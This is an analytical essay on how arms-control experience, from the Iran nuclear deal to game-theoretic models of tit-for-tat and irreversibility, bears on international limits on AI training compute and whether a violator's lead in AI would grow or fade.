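In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Enrichment uses centrifuges, which are fast-spinning tubes, to raise the share of the uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a share of 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action or JCPOA, capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. It also restricted Iran's enrichment plants to its oldest type of centrifuge, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

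In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and began restoring American sanctions, although the inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran waited a year, then departed from the deal in stages, roughly two months apart. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium and began enriching to about 4.5 per cent. It dropped the limits on centrifuge research in September and restarted enrichment at its underground Fordow plant in November. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on its enrichment work, though it would keep cooperating with the inspectors. The foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran could reverse all these steps once the other parties met their obligations.

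Iran's gradual steps gave the other governments time to react, and the early ones were small. But Iran could not impose comparable sanctions on the United States, so it answered economic pressure with nuclear work rather than in kind. It directed its demands to save the deal largely at Britain, France and Germany, not at the United States, which had withdrawn. The three European countries had stayed in the deal and set up a special channel for trade with Iran, but they could not lift American sanctions.

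On 14 January 2020 the three European governments opened the deal's dispute process. In a joint statement released by the UK government, they said they did so because some of Iran's measures had "irreversible consequences".

### Uranium, machines and experience

Iran's claim was partly true. It could dilute its enriched uranium or send it abroad, and it could take centrifuges apart and store them under seal. It had done all of this after signing the deal, when it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and removed roughly two-thirds of its installed centrifuges.

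Iran could not undo what its engineers had learned. In June 2022, when Iran was running more than 2,000 advanced centrifuges, France, Germany and the UK (the E3) complained that it was accumulating "knowledge with irreversible consequences" and that each advance made a return to the 2015 nuclear deal harder, according to the UK government's *E3 statement to the IAEA Board of Governors* (2022). An earlier joint statement from the UK government used similar words about enriching uranium to 60 per cent and producing uranium metal, a material for bomb cores.

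Experience with better centrifuges would make the old limits less effective even if Iran obeyed them again. Suppose a new machine does the work of five old ones. A secret plant that once needed 5,000 machines would then need only 1,000, in a smaller building that used less power. Better AI training methods weaken a limit on compute in the same way. The European complaint is somewhat overstated, though, because the deal allowed limited research on several advanced models and was due to relax its restrictions over time. Iran would probably have gained part of this experience later anyway.

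Even Iran's centrifuges became difficult to account for. Iran cut back inspectors' access in 2021 and later removed monitoring cameras. By March 2025 the IAEA had reported that it "will not be able to restore" a continuous record of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made, according to the UK government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, March 2025* (2025). Iran could still have dismantled every centrifuge at its declared sites, but nobody else could have been sure that there were no others. Uncounted copies of a model's weights pose much the same problem, though in Iran's case it arose only after years without full monitoring.

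### How the sequence ended

Talks on reviving the deal opened in Vienna in 2021. Iran began enriching to 60 per cent after an attack on its Natanz plant that spring, while Washington kept its sanctions in force during the talks, as Iran International's *European powers warn Iran over nuclear violations* reported. Many analysts saw Iran's move as both an answer to the attack and a way to press the United States. The negotiators drafted a text, but it never took effect. In June 2024, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling on Iran to cooperate, Iran announced thousands of additional centrifuges. The German Foreign Office published a joint statement rejecting the resolution as a justification for them.

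By June 2025 Iran's installed enrichment capacity was more than ten times the deal's limit, according to the UK government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, June 2025* (2025). Its uranium stock was nearly 50 times the limit and included more than 440 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Inspectors then lost track of the entire enriched stock, according to a joint statement by Britain, France and Germany that September, the UK government's *IAEA Board of Governors on the JCPoA, September 2025* (2025). After six years of departures from the deal, inspectors could not account for even the uranium, which was the gain Iran could most easily have given back.

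The deal still gave the three governments one powerful response. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious violation, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that vote, a violator's allies could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the provision expired, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China disputed that the step was legal.

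The sanctions put economic pressure back on Iran, but they did not restore the limits, the inspectors' records or Iran's cooperation. In March 2026 the three governments were still urging Iran to negotiate and cooperate fully with the inspectors, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026).

Irreversible knowledge was only one cause of this failure, since American sanctions and distrust on all sides would have made a return difficult anyway. But the case still differs from 1963, when the Soviet Union and the United States had both gained knowledge from their own tests before they agreed on the new limit. Only Iran was gaining nuclear experience, and a return to the old terms became steadily less attractive to the others. They had no equivalent gain to offset Iran's, because Britain, France and the United States already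 had nuclear weapons, and Germany had renounced them.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

A state that has learned to build a better warhead still has to build it, and a state that can enrich uranium quickly still needs the uranium and a plant. This work takes time and leaves evidence for others to find. In September 1961 American analysts thought it very unlikely that the new Soviet tests could lead to usable weapons within the next few months. A trained AI model needs no comparable production before it can be used. Controls on chips might limit how widely its owner could use it, but they would not impose the years of production that usually separate a test from a new missile force.

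Rivals would also find it harder to judge the size of a forbidden gain in AI. Bethe's panel had debris to analyse, and Kennedy could choose his tests with a fair idea of what Soviet scientists had learned. A training run leaves no debris, and although a rival might infer the amount of compute from electricity use or satellite images, that would not reveal how well the model worked or what it could do. Daley argues that a monitoring system that finds a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He also points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, and that there may be no similar basis for restraint if an AI race could give one country a lasting monopoly.

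Fallout also gave the public and politicians in many countries a reason to oppose atmospheric tests, and it gave both superpowers a reason to stop them regardless of the military balance. A secret training run does no comparable harm to bystanders, so a government that broke a limit would face less outside pressure to return to it.

Kennedy rejected a standby programme because scientists would drift away from experiments they might never run, but AI developers would have plenty of permitted work below a training limit. The same engineers and chips could move to a larger run if a rival cheated. A government might therefore be able to hold back after a suspected breach without losing the ability to respond, as long as it had adequate chips and its rival's head start did not grow too quickly.

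Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether that second condition held for nuclear weapons. According to the White House paper, some believed nuclear research had no practical limit, so the United States would need a very large testing effort for as long as the arms race lasted. Others thought there was a limit to what a weapon could do, and that at the highest yields the two sides could maintain a stand-off with relatively little effort. Kennedy leaned towards the second view, and the modest gains that American reviewers found in the 1962 Soviet tests were consistent with it. This made the treaty easier to accept, because a rival's head start loses much of its value in a field with diminishing returns. If leads in AI grow instead, a government could not leave a violator's gain in place as safely as Kennedy had offered to.

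## Does a small lead in AI grow or fade?

Kennedy could accept what Soviet scientists had learned because his advisers expected the Soviets to learn less and less from further tests. A government that discovered a forbidden training run would want to know whether further AI training also brings diminishing returns. It would need to distinguish the violator's absolute gain, meaning what it can now do that it could not do before, from its relative lead, meaning how far it is ahead of its rival.

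A matched response can close the lead, but it leaves both sides with the new capability. This may not matter much for a model that interprets radar signals, as in the earlier example. But a forbidden model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen makes the world less safe whoever is ahead, and a rival that trains an equivalent adds a second place from which that ability could leak.

A small lead can become a large advantage in several ways. Research advances can speed up further research, a capability can be nearly worthless until it crosses a threshold, or the first to finish a contest can win everything. The evidence for each is different, although people often call all of them compounding.

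### Research that speeds itself up

Let A stand for a party's AI capability in some arbitrary unit, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is how fast capability grows, k is a constant, and p measures how strongly existing capability contributes to further progress. With p at 1, a party with 10 per cent more capability advances 10 per cent faster. With p at 2 it advances 21 per cent faster, and with p at 0.5 only about 5 per cent faster.

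In this example, k is 1, a violator starts at 1.1 and its rival starts at 1.0. The table shows where they stand after 0.9 units of time. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be a month or a decade.

| p | Rival | Violator | Ratio | Violator's lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 1.07 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 10 | 110 | 11 | 0.091 |

The bottom row is the easiest to check by hand. With p at 2, the equation makes 1/A fall by one for each unit of time. The rival's 1/A falls from 1 to 0.1, so its capability is 10. The violator's falls from 0.909 to 0.009, so its capability is 110. A moment later the violator's capability would be infinite, so the equation must stop describing anything real before then.

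The lead in time barely differs between the rows, and within each row it never changes. For every p, the rival reaches 1.1 after roughly a tenth of a unit and then follows the violator's path with that delay. So when p is 2, the violator ends up eleven times as capable as its rival, but the rival is no further behind in time than at the start. The lead in time grows only if the violator also gets something its rival will lack on reaching the same level, such as extra chips bought with the proceeds, or if an agreement holds the rival back. It shrinks if the rival can learn from the violator's discoveries.

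Suppose the rival answers at time 0.9 with a step of 0.1, the same size as the original breach. The step closes about 70 per cent of the gap in capability when p is 0.5, about 40 per cent when p is 1, and about 0.1 per cent when p is 2.

### How strong is the feedback?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three cases to algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If the feedback is below 1, progress slows unless someone keeps adding researchers or chips. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady percentage rate, and above 1 it accelerates without more of either.

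The strength of the feedback depends on two forces. Ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures, and this alone has kept the feedback well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. But better algorithms also make better models, which can help find the next improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this loop is strong enough using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Past data suggest that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They assume that 1 per cent more research input eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, since the resulting 15 per cent gain in efficiency would add about one more point.

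Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that the company's models made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The researchers think the staff probably overestimated their gain. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

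The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement when every stage of training is counted. Putting that figure into the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the generous estimate of 9 per cent would exceed. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of research is achieving less, and the feedback is weaker. The feedback was probably below 1 on average after early 2025, but it is unclear where it stood by late 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think it is strengthening.

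Even a feedback above 1 might not last. Suppose half of a training run's cost comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it cannot. However much AI improves the first process, the run will still cost at least half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, since progress speeds up until the part AI cannot improve dominates the cost.

The acceleration might also be limited to certain fields. AI systems improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics, and a state could get far ahead there without gaining a similar advantage in intelligence analysis or logistics. A rival worried mostly about military uses would then face a smaller problem than the growth in research ability suggested. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid progress could turn small differences in technical skill between firms or governments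 into large differences in power.

### Would the shortage of chips stop it?

A forbidden training run might give a state thousands of automated researchers, but they would still need chips to test their ideas. Economists would ask whether compute and intellectual labour are substitutes, meaning more of one can make up for less of the other, or complements, meaning a shortage of either slows research.

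Epoch AI argued that a fixed stock of chips would severely limit how much AI researchers could speed up software progress, based on an estimate of how easily workers can replace machinery in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that if AI research behaved like manufacturing, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold without more chips. Estimates from other economic studies give ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

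Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, doubts that these figures apply. They come from industries in which the ratio of workers to machines changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply intellectual labour by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more factory workers, not cleverer ones. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

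A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models teach anything important, and that better algorithms don't let anyone run more of them. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is a good point, but laboratories were also hiring rapidly in those years, which may have hidden a bottleneck in large experiments.

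Forethought put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. It defined such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year and without more hardware. A much smaller acceleration would be enough to upset a matched response.

Attempts to settle the question with data from AI companies have made little progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which suggested that the two were good substitutes. An elasticity above 1 indicates substitutes,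 and one below 1 indicates complements. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because such experiments had become more expensive. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would make compute and labour almost perfect complements.

They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption could distort the results if the true ratio shifted over the years, though not if it stayed constant, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to research for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning,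 which is training by trial and error. Their estimates were very uncertain and fell on both sides of the critical value of 1. They want companies to test the question directly, for example by giving some teams more compute and others more staff.

### Inside one company

The most direct evidence comes from companies that use their own models to build the next ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In September it said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, which people still supervised.

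These numbers measure activity, not progress. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace at which its AI advances. One reason may be that people cannot check new code as fast as Claude writes it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes instantaneous, the project is only twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that fully designs its own successor has not yet been achieved and is not inevitable.

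The absence of a doubling in pace is only mildly reassuring for an agreement. The share of work led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so an average over the past year may be a poor guide to the next one. Even a smaller permanent increase in pace of, say, a third would give a violator four months of extra progress over a year.

### Capabilities that switch on

A lead can suddenly matter more even if nobody's research has sped up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed about two months later, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

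Mythos Preview completed 38 per cent more steps of the attack than the other model. But an attack that stops halfway may be worth little to someone who wants to seize a network, and Mythos Preview finished the whole attack almost a third of the time, while the other model never did. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-protected real one would presumably be harder to seize.

Long chains of steps make such jumps likely. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent reliability it finishes 19 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 72 per cent. A violator at 99 per cent therefore succeeds almost four times as often as a rival at 95 per cent. Once the violator reaches 99.9 per cent and the rival 99 per cent, they succeed 97 and 72 per cent of the time. The lead has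 faded, but both can now take over the network most of the time.

Being first to cross a threshold is therefore valuable for about as long as the rival needs to cross it too. For cyberattacks, even a few months could be serious, since an attacker can steal files or plant hidden access that outlasts its lead. A rival would also struggle to choose a matching response, because it cannot tell from the size of a training run which thresholds the model has crossed. A run twice the permitted size might produce a slightly better assistant, or the first model that can complete an entire cyberattack.

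### Contests that the first arrival wins

In the 1980s, economists studied the value of a small head start using models of firms racing for a patent. In a simple example, a patent worth 100 goes to the first firm to complete a project, and each month of work costs a firm 1 and completes one stage. The leader has four stages left and the follower has five. The leader will keep going, since it stands to gain 96, so the follower knows that it would finish a month too late. The follower does best to quit at once, although it is only one stage behind.

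Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found conditions under which an arbitrarily small head start drives the other firm out, but also that rivalry survives if the follower has some way to overtake. Chance can let it overtake. If each month's work in the example succeeds only half the time, the follower finishes first in about 26 per cent of races. Its expected winnings from staying in are then 26, and its average cost before somebody wins is less than 8, so it does better to stay in than to quit.

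*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models races in which progress depends partly on luck. The leader tends to work harder than the follower, so a small lead tends to widen, although the follower still has some chance of winning. Both work harder as the gap narrows. This is awkward for an arms-control partner, because both sides could be most tempted to race when its response has almost closed the gap.

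Whether AI resembles a patent race depends on whether there is a finish line. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" if AI systems help to make smarter ones (quoted in Whitfill and Wu). The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical about the military version of this idea. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even AI matching or exceeding human abilities across most tasks would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker could not rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off any network and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

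If Fearon is right, no lead in AI would settle everything between two nuclear powers, although one could still gain a great deal in wealth, espionage or conventional weapons. But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same volume, points out that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke a preventive attack even if the breakthrough were technically impossible. A firm that expects to lose a patent race can drop out and do something else, which is harder for a state that expects to lose its security.

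Beliefs about what a lead would bring also affect whether countries agree to limits at all. If a large lead brought the lasting monopoly that Daley considers possible, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the country ahead would have little reason to join an agreement.

### Why leads in AI have faded so far

Leads in the open market have been small. Arena is a website where people compare the answers of unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top four companies were within 25 points of one another there in March 2026. The points work like chess ratings, so a gap of 25 means voters prefer the stronger model about 54 per cent of the time. Anthropic led the Chinese company DeepSeek by 79 points, which corresponds to about 61 per cent.

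The leader also changes quickly. On the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead at 53 points in early September 2026. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model led alone with 58. Some of this movement reflects timing, since the company with the newest model tends to look strongest.

Followers have kept up less well than the voting on Arena suggests. Even there, the gap between the best openly available model and the best closed one widened from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. In September, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its own open model, which it presented as the strongest of its kind, scored about 46 points on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with the leader's 58. Voters judging everyday answers may not notice differences that show up on harder tests. *International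 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

A steady lag of seven months is compatible with strong compounding, because in the growth equation the lag in time stays constant for every value of p, even when one party ends up eleven times as capable as the other. To find out whether p is above 1, an observer would have to check whether the leader's progress was accelerating on a fixed supply of researchers and chips. Changes in who leads are better evidence than a steady lag, because in the equation the party that starts behind never overtakes. Real companies do overtake each other, so luck, money, shared knowledge or the timing of large training runs must often outweigh any advantage of being ahead.

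Followers also need less compute than the leader did, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Epoch AI's figure of 3 is for basic training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure of 60, from December 2025, reflects how little compute later developers need to match an earlier leading model. A developer seven months behind needs about half the leader's compute at the lower rate and about an eleventh at the higher rate. The higher figure probably includes help from the leader, since followers can read its papers, hire its staff and train on its models' answers.

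### What would carry over to a secret run

Most of the evidence that leads fade comes from a race in which nobody had agreed to limits. Under an agreement, a rival that complied would not be training larger models and might not know it had fallen behind. If the breach were secret, the rival also could not use the violator's product or read about its methods. Spies and departing employees might still spread some of the knowledge, but the seven-month lag between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to how quickly a rival would catch up after such a breach.

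Secrecy would also hold the violator back. In the open market, better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues count as a further feedback loop. A state that hid its model could not sell access to it openly. It would also have to run its experiments on hidden chips or disguise the experiments as permitted work, so if compute is the bottleneck, a secret lead should compound more slowly than a public one. This is a reason to watch chips closely even when inspectors cannot find the weights.

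The evidence from inside AI companies is the most relevant, because a violator would use its model much as Anthropic uses Claude, to help build the next one. It suggests that models become useful for research well before they can fully automate it. But Anthropic has a very large supply of chips and can deploy Claude across its entire staff, so a small secret team might get less from an equally capable model.

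Under a limit on training compute, a rival would keep some of its ability to match a leader's gains with less compute. Finke expects progress to continue because developers would go on improving their data and algorithms. Suppose a violator uses twice the permitted compute, and its law-abiding rival's methods become three times as efficient each year. After about seven and a half months, the rival can match the forbidden run without exceeding the limit. The violator will have advanced by then, so the rival will have matched the original gain without closing the lead.

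Seven and a half months may be too low an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found improvement of about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales and about 1.5 times at small ones. At 1.5 times a year, the rival would need around 20 months. Some new algorithms may also help only with more compute than the limit allows, in which case a breach would bring the violator gains that no one could reproduce below the limit.

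The patent models apply least well to a secret breach. Firms in these models can usually see each other's progress, but a rival unaware of the breach would not know it was behind and so would have no reason to quit. It would be discouraged only later, when it learned of the breach and had to guess how far ahead the violator was.

Thresholds do not depend on who else is racing, so AISI's 32-step network test would be as informative about a secret model as about a public one. But AISI tests models that companies give it, and nobody would hand over a forbidden one. A government could still test its own permitted models. If they already completed all 32 steps in a few attempts out of ten, the government could assume that a somewhat larger training run had given its rival a model that could reliably attack networks. If they usually stopped at step five, one modest breach would be less alarming,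 and the government could take longer to respond.

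## What happens to tit-for-tat when a move cannot be taken back?

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments in a game where cheating affected the next round only through the other player's memory of it. A forbidden training run may give the violator a lasting advantage, which weakens the threat of a matched response. If the response cannot be undone, the threat keeps its full strength, but every mistaken response is permanent.

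### What cheating has to cost

In each round of Axelrod's game, each player got 3 points if both cooperated (R, the reward) and 1 point if both cheated (P, the punishment). If only one cheated, the cheater got 5 points (T, the temptation) and the other got 0 (S, the sucker's payoff). For an arms limit, R stands for the agreement, P for an open race, T for exceeding the limit alone and S for keeping it alone. The point values are arbitrary.

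Whether a government benefits overall from cheating depends on how much it cares about the future. The discount factor, d, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. If d is 0.9 and each round lasts a year, a point next year is worth 0.9 points now. A leader who faces an election, or who expects the agreement to collapse anyway, has a lower d.

Take the harshest response, in which the rival answers one breach by racing for ever. A government that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A government that cheats gets T once and P from then on, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Compliance is at least as good if

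d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

Cheating gains a government 2 points once and loses it 2 points in every later round. When d is 0.5, the later losses add up to 2 points in today's terms, so the government is indifferent between cheating and complying. Any more patient government does better to comply.

### An advantage that survives the response

The standard game has no place for a lead that outlasts the response, but it is easy to add one. Let e be the edge that the violator keeps in every round after its rival has matched the breach, so that it gets P + e in the race instead of P. The condition becomes

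d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − e)

| Lasting edge (e) | Violator's payoff in each round of the race | Patience needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | Impossible |

With an edge of 2, the violator gets 3 points a round in the race, the same as under the agreement, and it has already had one round at 5. No government would therefore lose by cheating, however patient it was. A matched response is inadequate in this sense when the violator still prefers the result to the agreement even after its rival has copied the forbidden run in full.

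An edge that fades does less harm. If it starts at 2 and halves each round, the patience needed is 0.67, the same as for an edge of 1 that never fades. If the edge grows, patience can make a government more likely to cheat. Suppose the edge grows by 10 per cent a year and the government's d is 0.95. Each year's edge is then worth more in today's terms than the one before, since 1.1 times 0.95 is greater than 1. Growth must stop eventually, because there is a limit to what being ahead is worth. But if it stops above 2 points, very patient governments would cheat for the distant gains, very impatient ones would cheat for the quick gain, and only those in between would comply.

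Slow detection can go into the same formula. If the rival needs n years to become confident of the breach, the violator collects 5 points in each of them, and the condition becomes

dⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − e)

For a government with d at 0.9 a year and no lasting edge to gain, the threat works with a detection lag of up to about six and a half years. With an edge of 1, the limit falls to just under four years. If the edge grows by half a point for each year the run stays hidden, the limit is a little over two and a half years. A long lag is therefore much less tolerable in a field where leads grow. Nobody has measured e for AI, and the evidence on whether leads compound fits a wide range of values.

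### When cooperation can only rise

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, the economists Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study a game in which two players each choose a level of cooperation in every round and can raise it or keep it the same, but never lower it. Each player's payoff rises with the other's cooperation and falls with its own.

When a move cannot be taken back, a player cannot cheat by withdrawing what it has already given. But the injured player also loses the usual punishment, which is to withdraw its own cooperation, and can only refuse to go further. The players therefore need some cooperation still to come, because an agreement that starts with full cooperation leaves them nothing to withhold. Lockwood and Thomas credit the basic insight to Thomas Schelling, who made the point in 1960.

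In their main example, a player's payoff in each round is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. The ideal level is 1, which gives each player half a point a round. If the players could withdraw cooperation, they could go straight to 1 as long as d was at least 0.5, because a cheat would get 1 point once and nothing afterwards. If they cannot withdraw it, neither will jump to 1, because the other could stay at 0 and get 1 point in every round from then on.

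With d at 0.8, the two players do best by starting at 0.4. A player that gives nothing in the first round gets 0.4 in that round and every later one, because the other then stays at 0.4. A player that keeps to the plan gets only 0.32 at first, but its payoff grows as both levels rise, and over time the two choices are worth exactly the same. The levels rise in shrinking steps to 0.5, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62, reach about 0.69 in the tenth round, and approach 0.8 without reaching it. If the players started slightly higher, at 0.41, the later increases would have to keep growing to stop either player from holding back. The levels would soon pass the ideal, beyond which further cooperation makes both worse off, so neither player would believe the other's promise to keep raising its level.

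The ceiling of 0.8 equals the discount factor because a player weighs a cost now against a benefit one round later. Near the ceiling, a player that skips its next small increase immediately saves a cost equal to about 0.8 of the benefit it gets from an equal increase by the other side. The other side stops only from the next round, so the player loses that benefit one round later, when it is worth 0.8 of a benefit now. The saving and the loss are therefore about equal near the ceiling, and above it the player always gains by skipping. More patient players get closer to the ideal.

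The result depends on the shape of the payoffs. If each extra unit of cooperation has the same cost and brings the same benefit, the players approach the ideal when d exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, and otherwise do not cooperate at all. At a cost of 0.6 per unit of benefit, players with d at 0.8 could go a quarter of the way to the ideal in the first round and reach 44 per cent by the second, while players with d at 0.6 or less would never start.

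Lockwood and Thomas apply this to disarmament, since complex weapons are difficult to rebuild once destroyed. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Lockwood and Thomas (1999) wrote that nuclear disarmament "must proceed gradually" because each country would prefer the other to destroy its stockpile first. The working paper also lets each player take back a small share of its cooperation in each round. A player then gains more by cheating, because it can withdraw a little as well as refuse to cooperate further, but the punishment also becomes harsher. For small amounts of reversibility, the harsher punishment outweighs the extra gain from cheating, and the players can sustain more cooperation than if their moves were fully irreversible. At least in this game, a state that could take back even part of what it had conceded would be a safer partner.

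In laboratory experiments, people behave roughly as the theory suggests, though less efficiently. Gallier and Sturm (2021), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, had participants contribute to a common pool under rules that prevented them from giving less than in the previous round, or made them give more. Participants started lower because they knew a generous start would bind them later. Their contributions then rose, but not by enough to make up for the early losses. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, also found that irreversibility lowered early contributions. A gap between two players in the first round also tended to last, so irreversibility made the outcome less equal as well as less efficient.

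### When restraint can only fall

Limits on AI training create the reverse of this game. A government that has held back for years can stop holding back tomorrow, so it can threaten to withdraw cooperation, but there is no way to restore cooperation afterwards.

In theory, irreversibility makes the threat stronger, because a response that can never end is the harshest one possible. The formulas above already assume a permanent response. If nobody cheated or made a mistake, no government would ever carry out the threat, and its permanence would do no harm. But a government might hesitate to carry it out, because matching a dangerous model would create a second one. Kennedy was similarly ready to leave Soviet test results unanswered in return for a reliable ban. A violator that expected such hesitation would have less to fear.

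If a response can be ended, it needs to last only as long as deterrence requires. With the payoffs above and d at 0.9, two rounds of punishment are enough, because the violator gains 2 points but loses 1.8 in the first round and 1.62 in the second, in today's terms. At 0.6, three rounds are enough. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, develop this idea for games in which players can revise their choices until a deadline. Their players follow a cooperative plan, retaliate for a limited time if anyone departs from it, and then return to it. Such strategies can deter cheating while tolerating an occasional mistake, and in simulations they held up better than strategies that never forgive. They require players to be able to undo their retaliation. A matching training run cannot be undone, so a punishment meant to last two rounds would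 be permanent.

### False alarms

The harm done by permanent responses depends largely on how often a government responds to a breach that did not happen. Suppose monitors wrongly convince a government in 5 per cent of quarters that its rival has broken the limit, and it answers each time with a forbidden run of its own. Over ten years, or 40 quarters, it takes two permanent steps on average although its rival never cheated. The chance of getting through the decade without a false alarm is about 13 per cent, and the chance of four or more is about 14 per cent. If each step doubled the size of the largest run, two steps would leave the countries training at four times the original limit. With a reversible response lasting two quarters, the same two alarms would lead to about a year of retaliation in total, and the original limit would still apply at the end of the decade.

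The rival sees an unprovoked breach and answers it, which can add further steps. Both countries are then one step higher, unless the first government mistakes the answer for another breach and moves up again. Ordinary tit-for-tat players caught in this pattern get 5 and 0 points in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 they could have had, until one of them leaves a move unanswered. Leaving a move unanswered would also stop the countries from moving up further, but it would not bring either of them back down.

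False alarms only slightly increase the temptation to cheat. If a false alarm ends the agreement for good, and the chance of one is q in each round, the condition d ≥ 0.5 becomes d(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. If q is 5 per cent, the patience needed rises only from 0.50 to about 0.53. But a false alarm would end the agreement after 20 quarters, or five years, on average, even if both governments had good reason to comply throughout.

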